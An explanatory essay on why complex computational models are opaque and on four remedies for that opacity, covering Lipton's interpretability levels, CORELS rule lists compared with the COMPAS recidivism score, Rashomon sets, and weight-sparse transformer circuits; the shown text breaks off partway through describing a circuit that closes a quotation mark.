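# Computational tractability and the opacity of complex models: four remedies and their limits

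## What it means for a model to be too complex to follow

A computer model performs a series of calculations on numbers and returns a result, such as a credit score or the next word of a sentence. Philosophers and computer scientists call a model opaque when the people who use or study it cannot tell how it produced its result. Sometimes this is because somebody is hiding the code. But even a person who has all of the model's code and numbers may be unable to follow it, because it has too many steps and too many interactions among them. Hajo Greif, a philosopher of computing at Warsaw University of Technology, calls this a problem of computational tractability. He thinks people can in principle reduce this kind of opacity in four ways: by making the model less complex, breaking it down into the elements that matter, reliably predicting how those elements behave, or building another model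 to interpret it.

Opaque models can still be useful. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) recalls that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running a calculation on many random inputs, even though those simulations were inscrutable in practice. But some physicists have objected to opacity. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes a plan at the Large Hadron Collider to let a machine-learning system decide which particle collisions to record. The detectors register 600 million collisions a second, and the software discards all but about 100. With the new system, nobody could reconstruct why a given collision had been discarded, and some of the physicists called the change a nightmare. Creel argues that people need to see into a computation to catch its errors, since they often have no other way to check the result.

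### Opaque to whom

Later writers most often cite the definition of opacity in Humphreys (2008), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. Under this definition, a process is epistemically opaque (opaque as regards knowledge) to an agent X at a time t exactly when X does not know at least one epistemically relevant element of the process at t. The process is essentially opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of these elements.

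Humphreys says little about which elements are relevant, except that this varies with the process and the person. One reader of a mathematical proof may need a certain step to accept the theorem, while another finds the same step too trivial to write down. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, defines an element as relevant to a person who can cite it to explain another element or the final output. It follows that a model is opaque only relative to a particular person. Zednik's example is a system that estimates the risk of lending to a bank's customers. The teller who types in an applicant's details needs to know what sort of entry each field takes and which output to pass on to the back office. The engineer who has to improve the system needs to know about the quantities between input and output, so the system can be opaque to the engineer even if it is transparent to the teller.

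Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, adds that opacity is relative to kinds of agent as well as to individuals. Humans can take in only certain kinds of information, in limited amounts and up to a certain complexity, and a computer that assists in research may have different limits. Humphreys' definition is also all or nothing, since a single unknown element makes a process opaque, and he leaves readers to define partial opacity. Greif reports that Beisbart (2021) treats opacity as a matter of degree, depending on how hard it is for humans to know and understand why the outcomes arise. This notion is more useful for judging a remedy, because most remedies leave something unknown.

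Humphreys described the opposite condition in an earlier book, *Extending Ourselves* (2004), where a process is transparent when someone can break the path from input to output into modular steps, each sound as a method both alone and together with the others. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives two circumstances in which this fails: the computation runs too fast for people to follow in detail, or no explicit algorithm links the inputs to the outputs. Creel objects to the mention of speed. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, yet anyone can check it afterwards from the code and the logs. The obstacle to checking is the number of steps, which for a long program could take more than a lifetime to go through by hand.

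### Marr's two types of theory

Humphreys drew on David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for processes with no explicit algorithm to find. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divides the solution of an information-processing problem into a theory of what the computation is and why, and an algorithm that carries it out. His example is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. Mathematicians understand the transform independently of any way of computing it, and several different algorithms compute it, including a serial one for ordinary computers and a parallel one based on optics. Marr says that a problem has a Type 1 theory when its solution can be divided this way.

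Some problems may have only a Type 2 theory. In these problems, many processes act at once, and their interaction "is its own simplest description". Marr's candidate was protein folding. Many influences act on a long chain of amino acids as it moves about in a fluid. Only a few matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, and most of the influences matter at some point. Any simplified theory has to leave some out, so it will go wrong somewhere. The most promising work on folding in 1977 put all the forces into a detailed model and ran it until the chain settled.

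In a footnote, Marr described a spectrum of problems between the two types rather than a strict dichotomy. He also warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that none exists. A large program that works can hide the few decisions essential to solving the problem among many administrative ones. Similarly, if a trained neural network looks tangled, inspecting it will not show whether the task has no simpler description or has one that nobody has found yet.

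### Greif's division and the four remedies

Greif's division follows Humphreys and Marr. He first considers problems that have an analytic solution, one that follows from a set of axioms, where reaching it takes more steps than a person could get through in a practical time. Computer-assisted proofs of mathematical theorems are of this kind. He contrasts them with problems that have no analytic solution, where the only way to learn how a system develops is to compute every step of its development. Problems of computational tractability are the ones with an analytic solution, and Greif holds that their opacity is not essential. (Philosophers disagree about which kind neural networks belong to.)

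Humphreys probably would not draw the line in the same place. He considers most processes in computational science essentially opaque because the computations are so fast and complex that no group of humans could in practice reproduce or understand them. By that standard, a computation with a known general solution would still be essentially opaque to humans if it were long enough. In the same article, though, he grants that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found analytic solutions for models that now lack them, which fits Greif's division better. Zednik offers a way to reconcile the two. He takes Humphreys' "impossible" in a practical sense, relative to an agent's time, money and computing power, so that better techniques can shrink what is impossible. Greif takes a similar view in a shorter paper, where opacity is essential exactly to the extent that an agent has no realistic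 means of getting past its constraints. If that is right, we can only find out how much of a large model's opacity is essential by trying the remedies.

The most direct remedy is reduction, such as replacing a long formula with a handful of rules. Decomposition leaves the model unchanged and divides it into elements that a person can understand one at a time and then put back together. An element is any part that serves the explanation, whether a rule, a single unit of a network or a whole module. Prediction requires less, because a person only learns to reliably predict what an element will do, perhaps without knowing why. The last remedy is to interpret the model using another model, usually called a surrogate model when it is simpler than the original and reproduces its behaviour.

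These are the methods of Explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people. Greif finds two premises behind them. The first is that people can reduce or model the complexity enough for a human to understand the result in the situation at hand. The second is that the algorithms and other computational elements are what matter in that situation.

There are good reasons to doubt the premise about which elements matter. Zednik points to deep neural networks that represent abstract properties of their data in ways that do not correspond neatly to individual numbers inside the network. Someone who knew all the numbers could still lack the elements that explain the network's behaviour. Greif argues more generally that the same few computational operations can model almost anything, so the operations alone do not determine what a model represents. A person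 might follow every calculation in a model of a physical process and still be unable to say how the model relates to the process. The loan applicant or the regulator may not even be trying to follow the calculations.

### Three meanings of "tractable"

Part of the difficulty in this literature is that "tractable" has at least three meanings. Greif's computational tractability concerns what a person can follow. In the usual mathematical sense, a model is analytically tractable if it has a general solution, often a closed-form formula, that gives results without computing every step. Computer scientists call a problem tractable when some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

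A model can be tractable in one of these senses and not in another. Humphreys discusses two pendulum examples from his critics Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss. For an ordinary pendulum with small swings, a formula gives the position at any moment. For a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, the equations can be solved only numerically, by a computer that works through one small time interval after another. The double pendulum is thus intractable in the analytic sense. Yet at a fixed interval, simulating it for twice as long takes only about twice as many steps, so the computation grows roughly linearly. Conversely, a search through all combinations of n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps, which is not polynomial, but three choices give only eight combinations, which anyone can go through on paper.

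Humphreys notes that measures of this growth leave out the actual time a machine takes. Logicians can ignore that, but how long a calculation takes matters to a forecaster, who needs the prediction before the weather arrives, and to anyone calculating by hand. Greif adds another ambiguity by also using "analytic tractability" for Humphreys' idea of decomposition into acceptable steps. This requirement is looser than having a closed-form solution, since a long program may consist entirely of acceptable steps even though the problem it solves has no general solution.

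### How quickly a model outgrows a person

Suppose a bank wants to score applicants on five numbers, such as income and existing debt. A linear score multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the products, so it needs five multiplications. A decision tree is a series of comparisons in which each answer determines the next comparison. In a full tree of depth five, every applicant passes through five comparisons, but the whole tree contains 31 comparisons and 2⁵ = 32 end points, called leaves.

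A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. In the plainest kind of network, each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. In an early version, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, the output was one if the weighted sum exceeded a threshold and zero otherwise. Developers choose the layers and the training procedure, but the training procedure normally sets the weights, adjusting them until the outputs fit the data. As Zednik observes, the developers themselves may therefore not know what a given weight contributes.

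A small network of this kind, with 10 inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and a single output neuron, requires 10 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 1 = 640 + 4,096 + 64 = 4,800 multiplications to produce the output for one applicant. A person who took ten seconds for each multiplication would need 13 hours and 20 minutes, not counting the additions.

| Model | Operations for one case | By hand, at ten seconds each | Size of the whole model |
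|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score, 5 inputs | 5 multiplications | 50 seconds | 5 weights |
| Decision tree, depth 5 | 5 comparisons | 50 seconds | 32 leaves |
| Decision tree, depth 20 | 20 comparisons | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 1,048,576 leaves |
| Network, layers of 10, 64, 64 and 1 | 4,800 multiplications | 13 hours 20 minutes | 4,800 weights |
| Linear score, 5,000 inputs | 5,000 multiplications | 13 hours 53 minutes | 5,000 weights |
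| Network, layers of 10, 128, 128 and 1 | 17,792 multiplications | 49 hours 25 minutes | 17,792 weights |

Doubling the width of the two middle layers nearly quadruples the work, because most of the weights lie between those layers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are mostly transformers, a kind of neural network that handles text as a sequence of short pieces. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each piece. Its attention layers carry information from one list to another, and its other layers work on each list separately, much like the small network above. A transformer with a billion weights, which is small for a language model, typically needs about a billion multiplications for each piece of text. At ten seconds per multiplication, one piece would take about 317 years.

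### Lipton's three levels

Much of computer scientists' vocabulary for these differences goes back to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) and work through the whole calculation of the output in a reasonable time. The trees in the table illustrate a complication he noticed. A person can work through any one case in a tree of depth 20 in a few minutes, but no one could read through all of its million leaves. There may therefore be two kinds of simulatability, one that depends on the work per case and one that depends on the size of the whole model.

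Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide. The smaller network in the table takes 960 times as long as the five-input score, slightly under three orders of magnitude, and most people would call the score simulatable and the network not simulatable. Researchers decide case by case what counts as simulatable. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability, and uses the share of correct answers that people gave to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) simply caps the depth of the decision trees.

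Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature. A linear score with 5,000 inputs, for example, takes longer to work through than a smaller network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise warns that even when each rule is simple, a very large number of them will be too much for anyone to work through in their head.

Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a medical decision tree might test whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, and a doctor can understand that test without looking at the rest of the tree. But Lipton cautions that the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who takes the weight on its own as the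 effect of vaccination could easily be misled.

Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean an understanding of the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but he knew of no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* instead uses the phrase to mean an understanding of the procedure the finished model follows to produce its output, such as finding the most similar past case and copying its label.

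*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions. For example, a person can calculate a linear score on five anonymous columns of data in a minute, which makes it simulatable, without being able to say what its weights mean. Lipton explicitly says that models with anonymous inputs are not decomposable.

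Greif's list only partly overlaps with Lipton's. Reduction is meant to make a model simulatable, and decomposition to make it decomposable. None of the four remedies corresponds to Lipton's algorithmic transparency, because Greif is concerned with how a model reaches its results and sets the training procedure aside. Greif also credits Lipton with predictability as a further factor, but it is not one of Lipton's levels. Lipton would class the use of a second model to interpret the first as post-hoc explanation. He separates this from transparency because such explanations may be useful but often do not show how a model works. A surrogate can give the same answers as the original in every case tested and still reach them in a different way.

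Creel objects to simulatability because tracing the path from one input to one output does not make a whole model transparent. If it did, a vast program would count as transparent as soon as someone had traced the one short path that ends in an error message. The objection also applies to reduction. Lipton might reply that a person must be able to trace every path, but there are too many possible inputs for that, and nobody could know they had covered them all without already having a map of the model. A patient person can trace how each neuron in a small neural network responds to an image and arrive at the right classification without knowing why the network classifies such images correctly, or how much any one neuron contributed. Similarly, someone who spends 13 hours working through the small network with a pencil gets one number for one applicant, but no rule for the next.

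### Where each remedy meets a concrete case

None of the four remedies can address secrecy or users' lack of technical training, which Jenna Burrell discussed in 2016 as separate causes of opacity.

Reduction means proposing a simpler model for the same job. This is easier when the task is modest and the inputs are few, as with a short list of rules that does the work of a commercial recidivism score, which estimates whether a defendant will offend again. It is much harder for language models, which researchers have tried to simplify by training them with most of the connections between neurons removed. Decomposition has been tried on a small network that adds numbers, which is simple enough for researchers to take apart completely. Researchers have also tried to split the activations of a large language model into features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one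 property of the text. They have tested prediction by trying to forecast when a single neuron in a language model will be active. Surrogates range from simple models that imitate a classifier's decisions to a substitute network that researchers use to trace how a language model arrived at an answer.

Two further cases concern the limits of the whole approach. Proofs that certain explanations are hard to compute bear on the premise that people can reduce or model the complexity at all. Climate simulations use equations that have no general solution, and according to Greif, some opacity would remain even if people completely understood the computation.

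## A short rule list in place of a recidivism score

According to *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020), judges in many US states use risk assessment tools to help decide the length of a sentence. Some of these tools belong to private companies. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now called equivant. Courts also use it for bail and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica claimed that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, which Northpointe denied. ProPublica also released the data behind its claim, the scores and criminal records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Researchers have since used this data to test whether a much simpler model could do the same job.

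COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes the calculation as the company documents it. A questionnaire supplies 137 variables, and groups of answers form subscales such as history of violence or substance abuse. A weighted sum of some subscales and the defendant's ages at the current and first offences gives a raw score. The company converts this to the ten-point scale by comparing it with a local population. The sum for violent crime has only five terms: the two ages, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and a subscale for work and education. The documentation writes every weight as "w" and does not give its value.

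### How CORELS searches for the best list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wanted to know whether any transparent model could predict reoffending as well as COMPAS. They chose rule lists, which are sequences of if-then rules. The first rule whose condition a person meets decides the prediction, and a default prediction covers everyone who meets none. Their algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), looks for the list with the smallest value of

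R = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The default does not count as a rule. For the Broward County data, the researchers set the penalty λ to 0.005, so an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point to be worth including.

CORELS builds its lists from conditions prepared in advance. The Broward data gave about 122 of them, each combining at most two facts, such as being male and being 18 to 20 years old. Since order matters, there are 122 × 121 × 120 = 1,771,440 ways to choose three conditions and almost 25 billion ways to choose five. CORELS avoids checking them all by using branch and bound, a method that can discard a partial list along with every longer list that begins with it.

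The algorithm starts from an empty list and adds rules at the end, one at a time. Each rule predicts whichever outcome is more common among the people it classifies. For each partial list, CORELS counts the errors among the people classified so far. Later rules cannot change these errors, because the first matching rule determines each person's prediction. The errors so far plus the penalty so far are therefore a lower bound on R for every list that begins with these rules.

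Suppose the best complete list found so far has R = 0.350. A partial list of four rules that already misclassifies 33.5% of defendants has a lower bound of 0.335 + 4 × 0.005 = 0.355, so CORELS discards it and all its extensions. If the partial list misclassified only 32.7%, its bound would be 0.347, and the list itself might still beat 0.350. But any extension would add at least one more 0.005 penalty, raising the bound to at least 0.352, so CORELS can still discard the extensions.

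When CORELS cannot rule out a partial list, it completes the list with a default prediction and calculates R. If the completed list beats the current best, it becomes the new best. CORELS then adds the partial list's possible one-rule extensions to a queue of partial lists to examine. Once the queue is empty, CORELS has evaluated or ruled out every list, and the current best is provably optimal. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* notes that the order of the queue may change the running time but not the answer, given enough time and memory.

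Angelino and colleagues proved several more results that shorten the search. A rule that applies to fewer than 0.5% of the training cases cannot reduce errors enough to offset its penalty. Two partial lists with the same conditions in a different order leave the same people unclassified, so CORELS only needs to keep the more accurate one. And if several defendants have identical recorded facts but different outcomes, any model based on those facts will get some of them wrong, which raises the lower bound.

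The proof of optimality covers only the training data, the chosen penalty and lists made from the given conditions. It can also take far longer than finding the list. The researchers timed CORELS on records of police stops in New York, with 46 conditions for predicting whether a searched person had a weapon:

| Penalty per rule | Rules in the best list | Average time to find it | Average total time, including the proof |
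|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 1,600 seconds |

A smaller penalty allows longer lists, so the number of candidate lists grows very quickly. Making a model simple enough for a person to follow can therefore require a lot of computation beforehand.

### The published list and two defendants

The list that Angelino and colleagues print as their main example predicts whether a defendant will face a new criminal charge within two years. In plain words, it is as follows:

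1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Anna and Ben are invented defendants. Anna is 22 and has two prior offences. She is not a man aged 18 to 20, but she meets the condition in the next line, so the list predicts a new charge. Ben is 45 and has three prior offences. He meets none of the conditions, so the list predicts no new charge, but one more prior offence would reverse the prediction. With a list this short, a reader can see the reason for each prediction without any arithmetic, although the smallest sufficient reason can be hard to compute for larger trees.

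If Anna had been 20, with the same two prior offences, she would have met none of the conditions, and the list would have predicted no new charge. There is no obvious reason why her risk should jump on her 21st birthday. Anyone who reads the list closely can find this flaw and argue about it.

To measure accuracy, the researchers divided 6,907 records into ten parts, learned a list from nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. The resulting lists differed slightly from the printed one, for instance with an age band of 21 to 22 instead of 21 to 23. On average they were right in 66.5% of test cases, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS if a score of 5 or more counts as predicting a new charge. The difference is negligible, because the results varied between the ten parts with a standard deviation of nearly two percentage points. Both are only modestly accurate. About 46%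 of the defendants faced a new charge, so always predicting "no" would have been right in about 54% of cases.

The test has some weaknesses. CORELS learned from the same county's records on which the researchers then compared the two models, so it may have benefited from patterns specific to that county. The company, equivant, made a similar complaint in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, objecting that a 2018 study that matched COMPAS with a simple formula had no independent validation sample. Reducing a ten-point score to yes or no also discards some of what COMPAS offers. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important error in the files on reoffending within two years, and *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) warns of measurement biases and errors in such datasets generally.

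A simple model can still be unfair. Angelino and colleagues found that both COMPAS and the rule lists produced more false alarms for black defendants than for white ones. In these data, black defendants tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 prior crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. With the rule list, people can at least see how age and prior offences lead to the difference. The researchers do not recommend their lists for use in court, and caution that the lists are not causal and do not account for how much harm different errors cause.

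### Was COMPAS complex or secret?

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend from functions a company keeps secret. She puts COMPAS in the second group. Experts designed it without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret COMPAS if the company published it.

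The number of inputs is in dispute. Critics often cite 137 variables, but equivant replies that most of them concern a defendant's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues' summary of the documentation seems to support this, since it lists 26 questionnaire items for the general reoffending score and 26 for the violence score, in addition to the two ages. The final step adds five terms, as many as the bank's linear score, which takes 50 seconds by hand. With the weights and the rules for the subscales, a patient person could probably work out a COMPAS score in a few minutes.

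COMPAS therefore seems to have been opaque mainly because its formula was secret, which also kept outsiders from checking the documentation. Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest raw scores at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record. If the formula were linear in age, as documented, these scores would lie on a straight line. But the general score falls by about 0.056 per year of age up to 33 and by only 0.021 per year after 50. The researchers concluded that COMPAS probably does not depend linearly on age, but they could not confirm this without the company's formula. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) adds that secret scores may violate defendants' right to due process, partly because it is hard to ensure that the inputs were correct.

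A longer questionnaire is still more likely to contain a mistake. Rudin supposes that staff mistype 1% of answers. With 130 answers, about 73% of forms would then contain at least one error. With 26 answers the figure would be 23%, and with the three facts in the rule list it would be 3%.

COMPAS, a secret score based on a questionnaire, was not measurably more accurate than a few public rules. But this does not show that reduction works on a model that is too complex to follow. Better evidence for that comes from the same experiment, in which Angelino and colleagues also ran eight other learning methods on the Broward data. These included random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and are too complex for a person to follow. The researchers found no statistically significant differences in accuracy between any of the methods.

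Even where it works, this kind of reduction replaces a model without explaining it. Two models that are each right in about 66% of cases could in principle disagree about two thirds of the defendants. Someone COMPAS scored an 8 cannot learn why from the rule list. Rudin still prefers replacement to a surrogate model, which may rely on different variables from the original.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

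Rudin thinks the rule list's success reflects more than luck with one dataset. Her argument starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

For example, when Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use only age and prior offences from the Broward data, it produced a list that predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three. This list was again about as accurate as COMPAS. But for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, the list printed above predicts a new charge, while the two-variable list predicts none.

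The Rashomon set contains all models whose error is within a small margin ε of that of the best model or a chosen reference model. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that definitions vary with the purpose of the study, with some using error on the training data and others using error on unseen data. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines the Rashomon ratio as the share of models in a given class that belong to the set.

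Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why a large Rashomon set should contain simple models. If each model is a point, with similar models close together, a large set may include a complex model and every model within some distance of it. Simple functions can often approximate complex ones, so if that distance is large enough, the set will also include a simpler function that is accurate. For example, there may be a smoother polynomial of lower degree near a wiggly one.

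The argument depends on whether the simpler class can approximate the complex one that closely. Even if it can, the argument shows only that a simpler model exists, and that model may still be too long for a person to work through. Someone also has to find the model, which is why algorithms such as CORELS matter.

Later work has tried to explain when the set will be large. *VAR* (2025) summarises two findings: noise in the data produces large Rashomon sets, and finite data inevitably leaves several models indistinguishably good. According to Rudin, noise makes the measured error vary more, so complex models do worse on new data and the analyst responds by choosing a simpler class. Good models then make up a larger share of that class. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) tested this last step on 19 datasets, with decision trees and linear models, and found that this share,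 the Rashomon ratio, fell as the class became more complex. The result supports that step, but a high ratio does not by itself show that the best simple model performs as well as the best complex one.

Breiman believed that accuracy generally requires complex models. Rudin replies that Breiman was probably thinking of linear models and of trees built by CART, his own 1984 algorithm. CART chooses one split at a time by rules of thumb, so it can miss a small tree that is just as accurate. Computers can now search much more thoroughly. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find the whole Rashomon set instead of a single best list.

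Practical evidence also supports Rudin. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants were supposed to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well, and one of them won a prize. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them. Rudin has suggested that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

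The same abundance of models makes it harder to learn about the world from a simple one. *VAR* points out that researchers usually judge a variable's importance from a single model, though other models in the Rashomon set may rank it differently. For example, only one of the two CORELS lists uses sex to make predictions. Readers can see exactly how a simple list reaches a prediction, but they can't conclude from it that the variables it uses cause crime.

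### Where the argument is weaker

Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of data in which each variable is meaningful, such as age or number of arrests, and the outcome is partly unpredictable. Two defendants with the same record may behave differently, and no model can tell them apart without more information. This limits how accurate any model can be, and simple models can often reach that limit. But the limit depends on what data people have recorded, and Angelino and colleagues expect risk predictions to improve with more and better data. Complex models might then predict better than simple ones.

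Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate image and language problems, and that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there than in recidivism prediction. If a photograph contains a chair, for example, the correct label is always "chair". Single pixels also mean little to a person, so even an accurate short rule list about pixels would not help much.

Medicine has both kinds of problem, and philosophers disagree about what it should do. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, compares three positions. One is to keep the complex model and explain its outputs afterwards. Another is held by those he calls reliabilists, who think accuracy matters more than explanation. They note that doctors already use drugs whose mechanisms they do not fully understand, if the benefit is established. Grote replies that a model's accuracy does not carry over to new settings as dependably as the results of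 a drug trial, because a hospital may use different cameras or treat different patients. In one study, many models that seemed able to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays were relying on cues such as text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders.

The remaining position is that models should be interpretable by design. Grote doubts that a strong version, which allows only simple architectures, is feasible in clinical medicine. He defends a moderate version that combines deep learning with interpretable components. His main example is a neural network for mammograms that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. Rudin describes a similar design for recognising birds. The network compares parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a particular species, and adds up the weighted similarities. A person can follow this sum, but a deep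 network still calculates each similarity, so most of the computation is as hard to follow as before.

### Whether people can use a small model

Everything so far assumes that a small, visible model helps the person who uses it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four randomised experiments. The 3,800 participants were laypeople, recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

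The main experiment had 1,250 participants, randomly split into five groups of about 250. One group had no model. The other four saw a model with either two variables (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. These four groups saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

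People who saw the two-variable model with its weights were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, so reduction did make the model more simulatable in this sense. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-variable model with hidden weights. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the participants.

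The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, and got much the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, which suggests that visible weights help little when there are too many.

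Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In another experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the last experiment, the researchers warned some of the 800 participants about the unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the weights again did worse if they got no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who did.

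These results come from one kind of model and one task, and judges with a rule list might behave differently. A rule list needs no multiplication, and a judge has more experience of defendants than most people have of Manhattan apartments. But a judge could make a similar mistake. The list omits the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge busy checking ages and prior offences might forget to consider it.

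The visible weights did help the researchers themselves. They chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the weights that the model would overprice it.

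## Language models trained with few connections

A short list of rules is unlikely to be able to write computer code, so researchers who want to simplify a language model have to keep the neural network and reduce what is inside it. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers at OpenAI with most of the weights set to exactly zero. A zero weight adds nothing to a sum, so it amounts to a missing connection, and a person tracing the calculation can skip it.

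In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly all the weights are nonzero. Each neuron connects to thousands of others and often responds to several unrelated things. Gao and colleagues hoped that limiting each neuron to a few connections would make training keep the steps for one task separate from those for others.

### How training removes connections

The models learned to predict the next token (a short piece of text) in Python programs. They represent each token as a list of numbers, and Gao and colleagues call each position in that list a channel. Neurons and attention layers read from some channels and write to others.

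Training begins with a dense network. After each adjustment of the weights, the procedure keeps the weights in every matrix that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps usually falls steadily over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if the next adjustment makes it large enough. Keeping one weight in 1,000 would leave only four of the 4,096 weights between the middle layers of the bank's small network, so a sparse model has to be very wide to be useful.

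The model keeps one dense part, a table that records, for each of the 2,048 possible tokens, how likely every token is to come next. The rest of the network therefore does not have to store these frequencies. The table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning, so the number of weights alone is a poor guide to how hard a part is to understand.

The researchers also set roughly three quarters of the activations to zero. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that restricts activations instead of weights.

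### Pruning the model to one task

Even a sparse model can have millions of nonzero weights, so Gao and colleagues studied one task at a time. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. Their circuits consist of nodes connected by edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. An edge is a nonzero weight.

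The pruning procedure gives each node a switch. Switching a node off means freezing its activation at its average over the training text, which researchers call mean ablation. The node then carries no information about the current input, but the sums that include it stay near their usual level. The procedure adjusts all the switches together to minimise

loss on the task + penalty × number of nodes left on.

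This resembles the sum that CORELS minimises, but pruning gives no proof that its result is optimal. It relies on an estimate of which switches to change, so a smaller circuit may exist. Finding the smallest one can be computationally very hard. The researchers did up to 256 pruning runs for each model and task to find good settings.

They then kept just enough nodes to reach a loss of 0.15. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, averaged over examples, so 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.15, or about 86%. Before measuring the loss, they rescaled the pruned model's final scores, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

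### The circuit that closes a quotation

In Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. After `print("hello`, for example, the model should predict `")` and not `')`. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges.

Two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a quotation has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.

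A later attention layer carries this information to the end of the text. In an attention layer, the current token supplies a number called a query, and each token up to that point supplies a key and a value. The layer multiplies the query by each key, turns the products into shares that add up to one, and sums the values weighted by those shares. In this circuit, the query is a positive constant, the detector neuron supplies the key, and the type neuron supplies the value.

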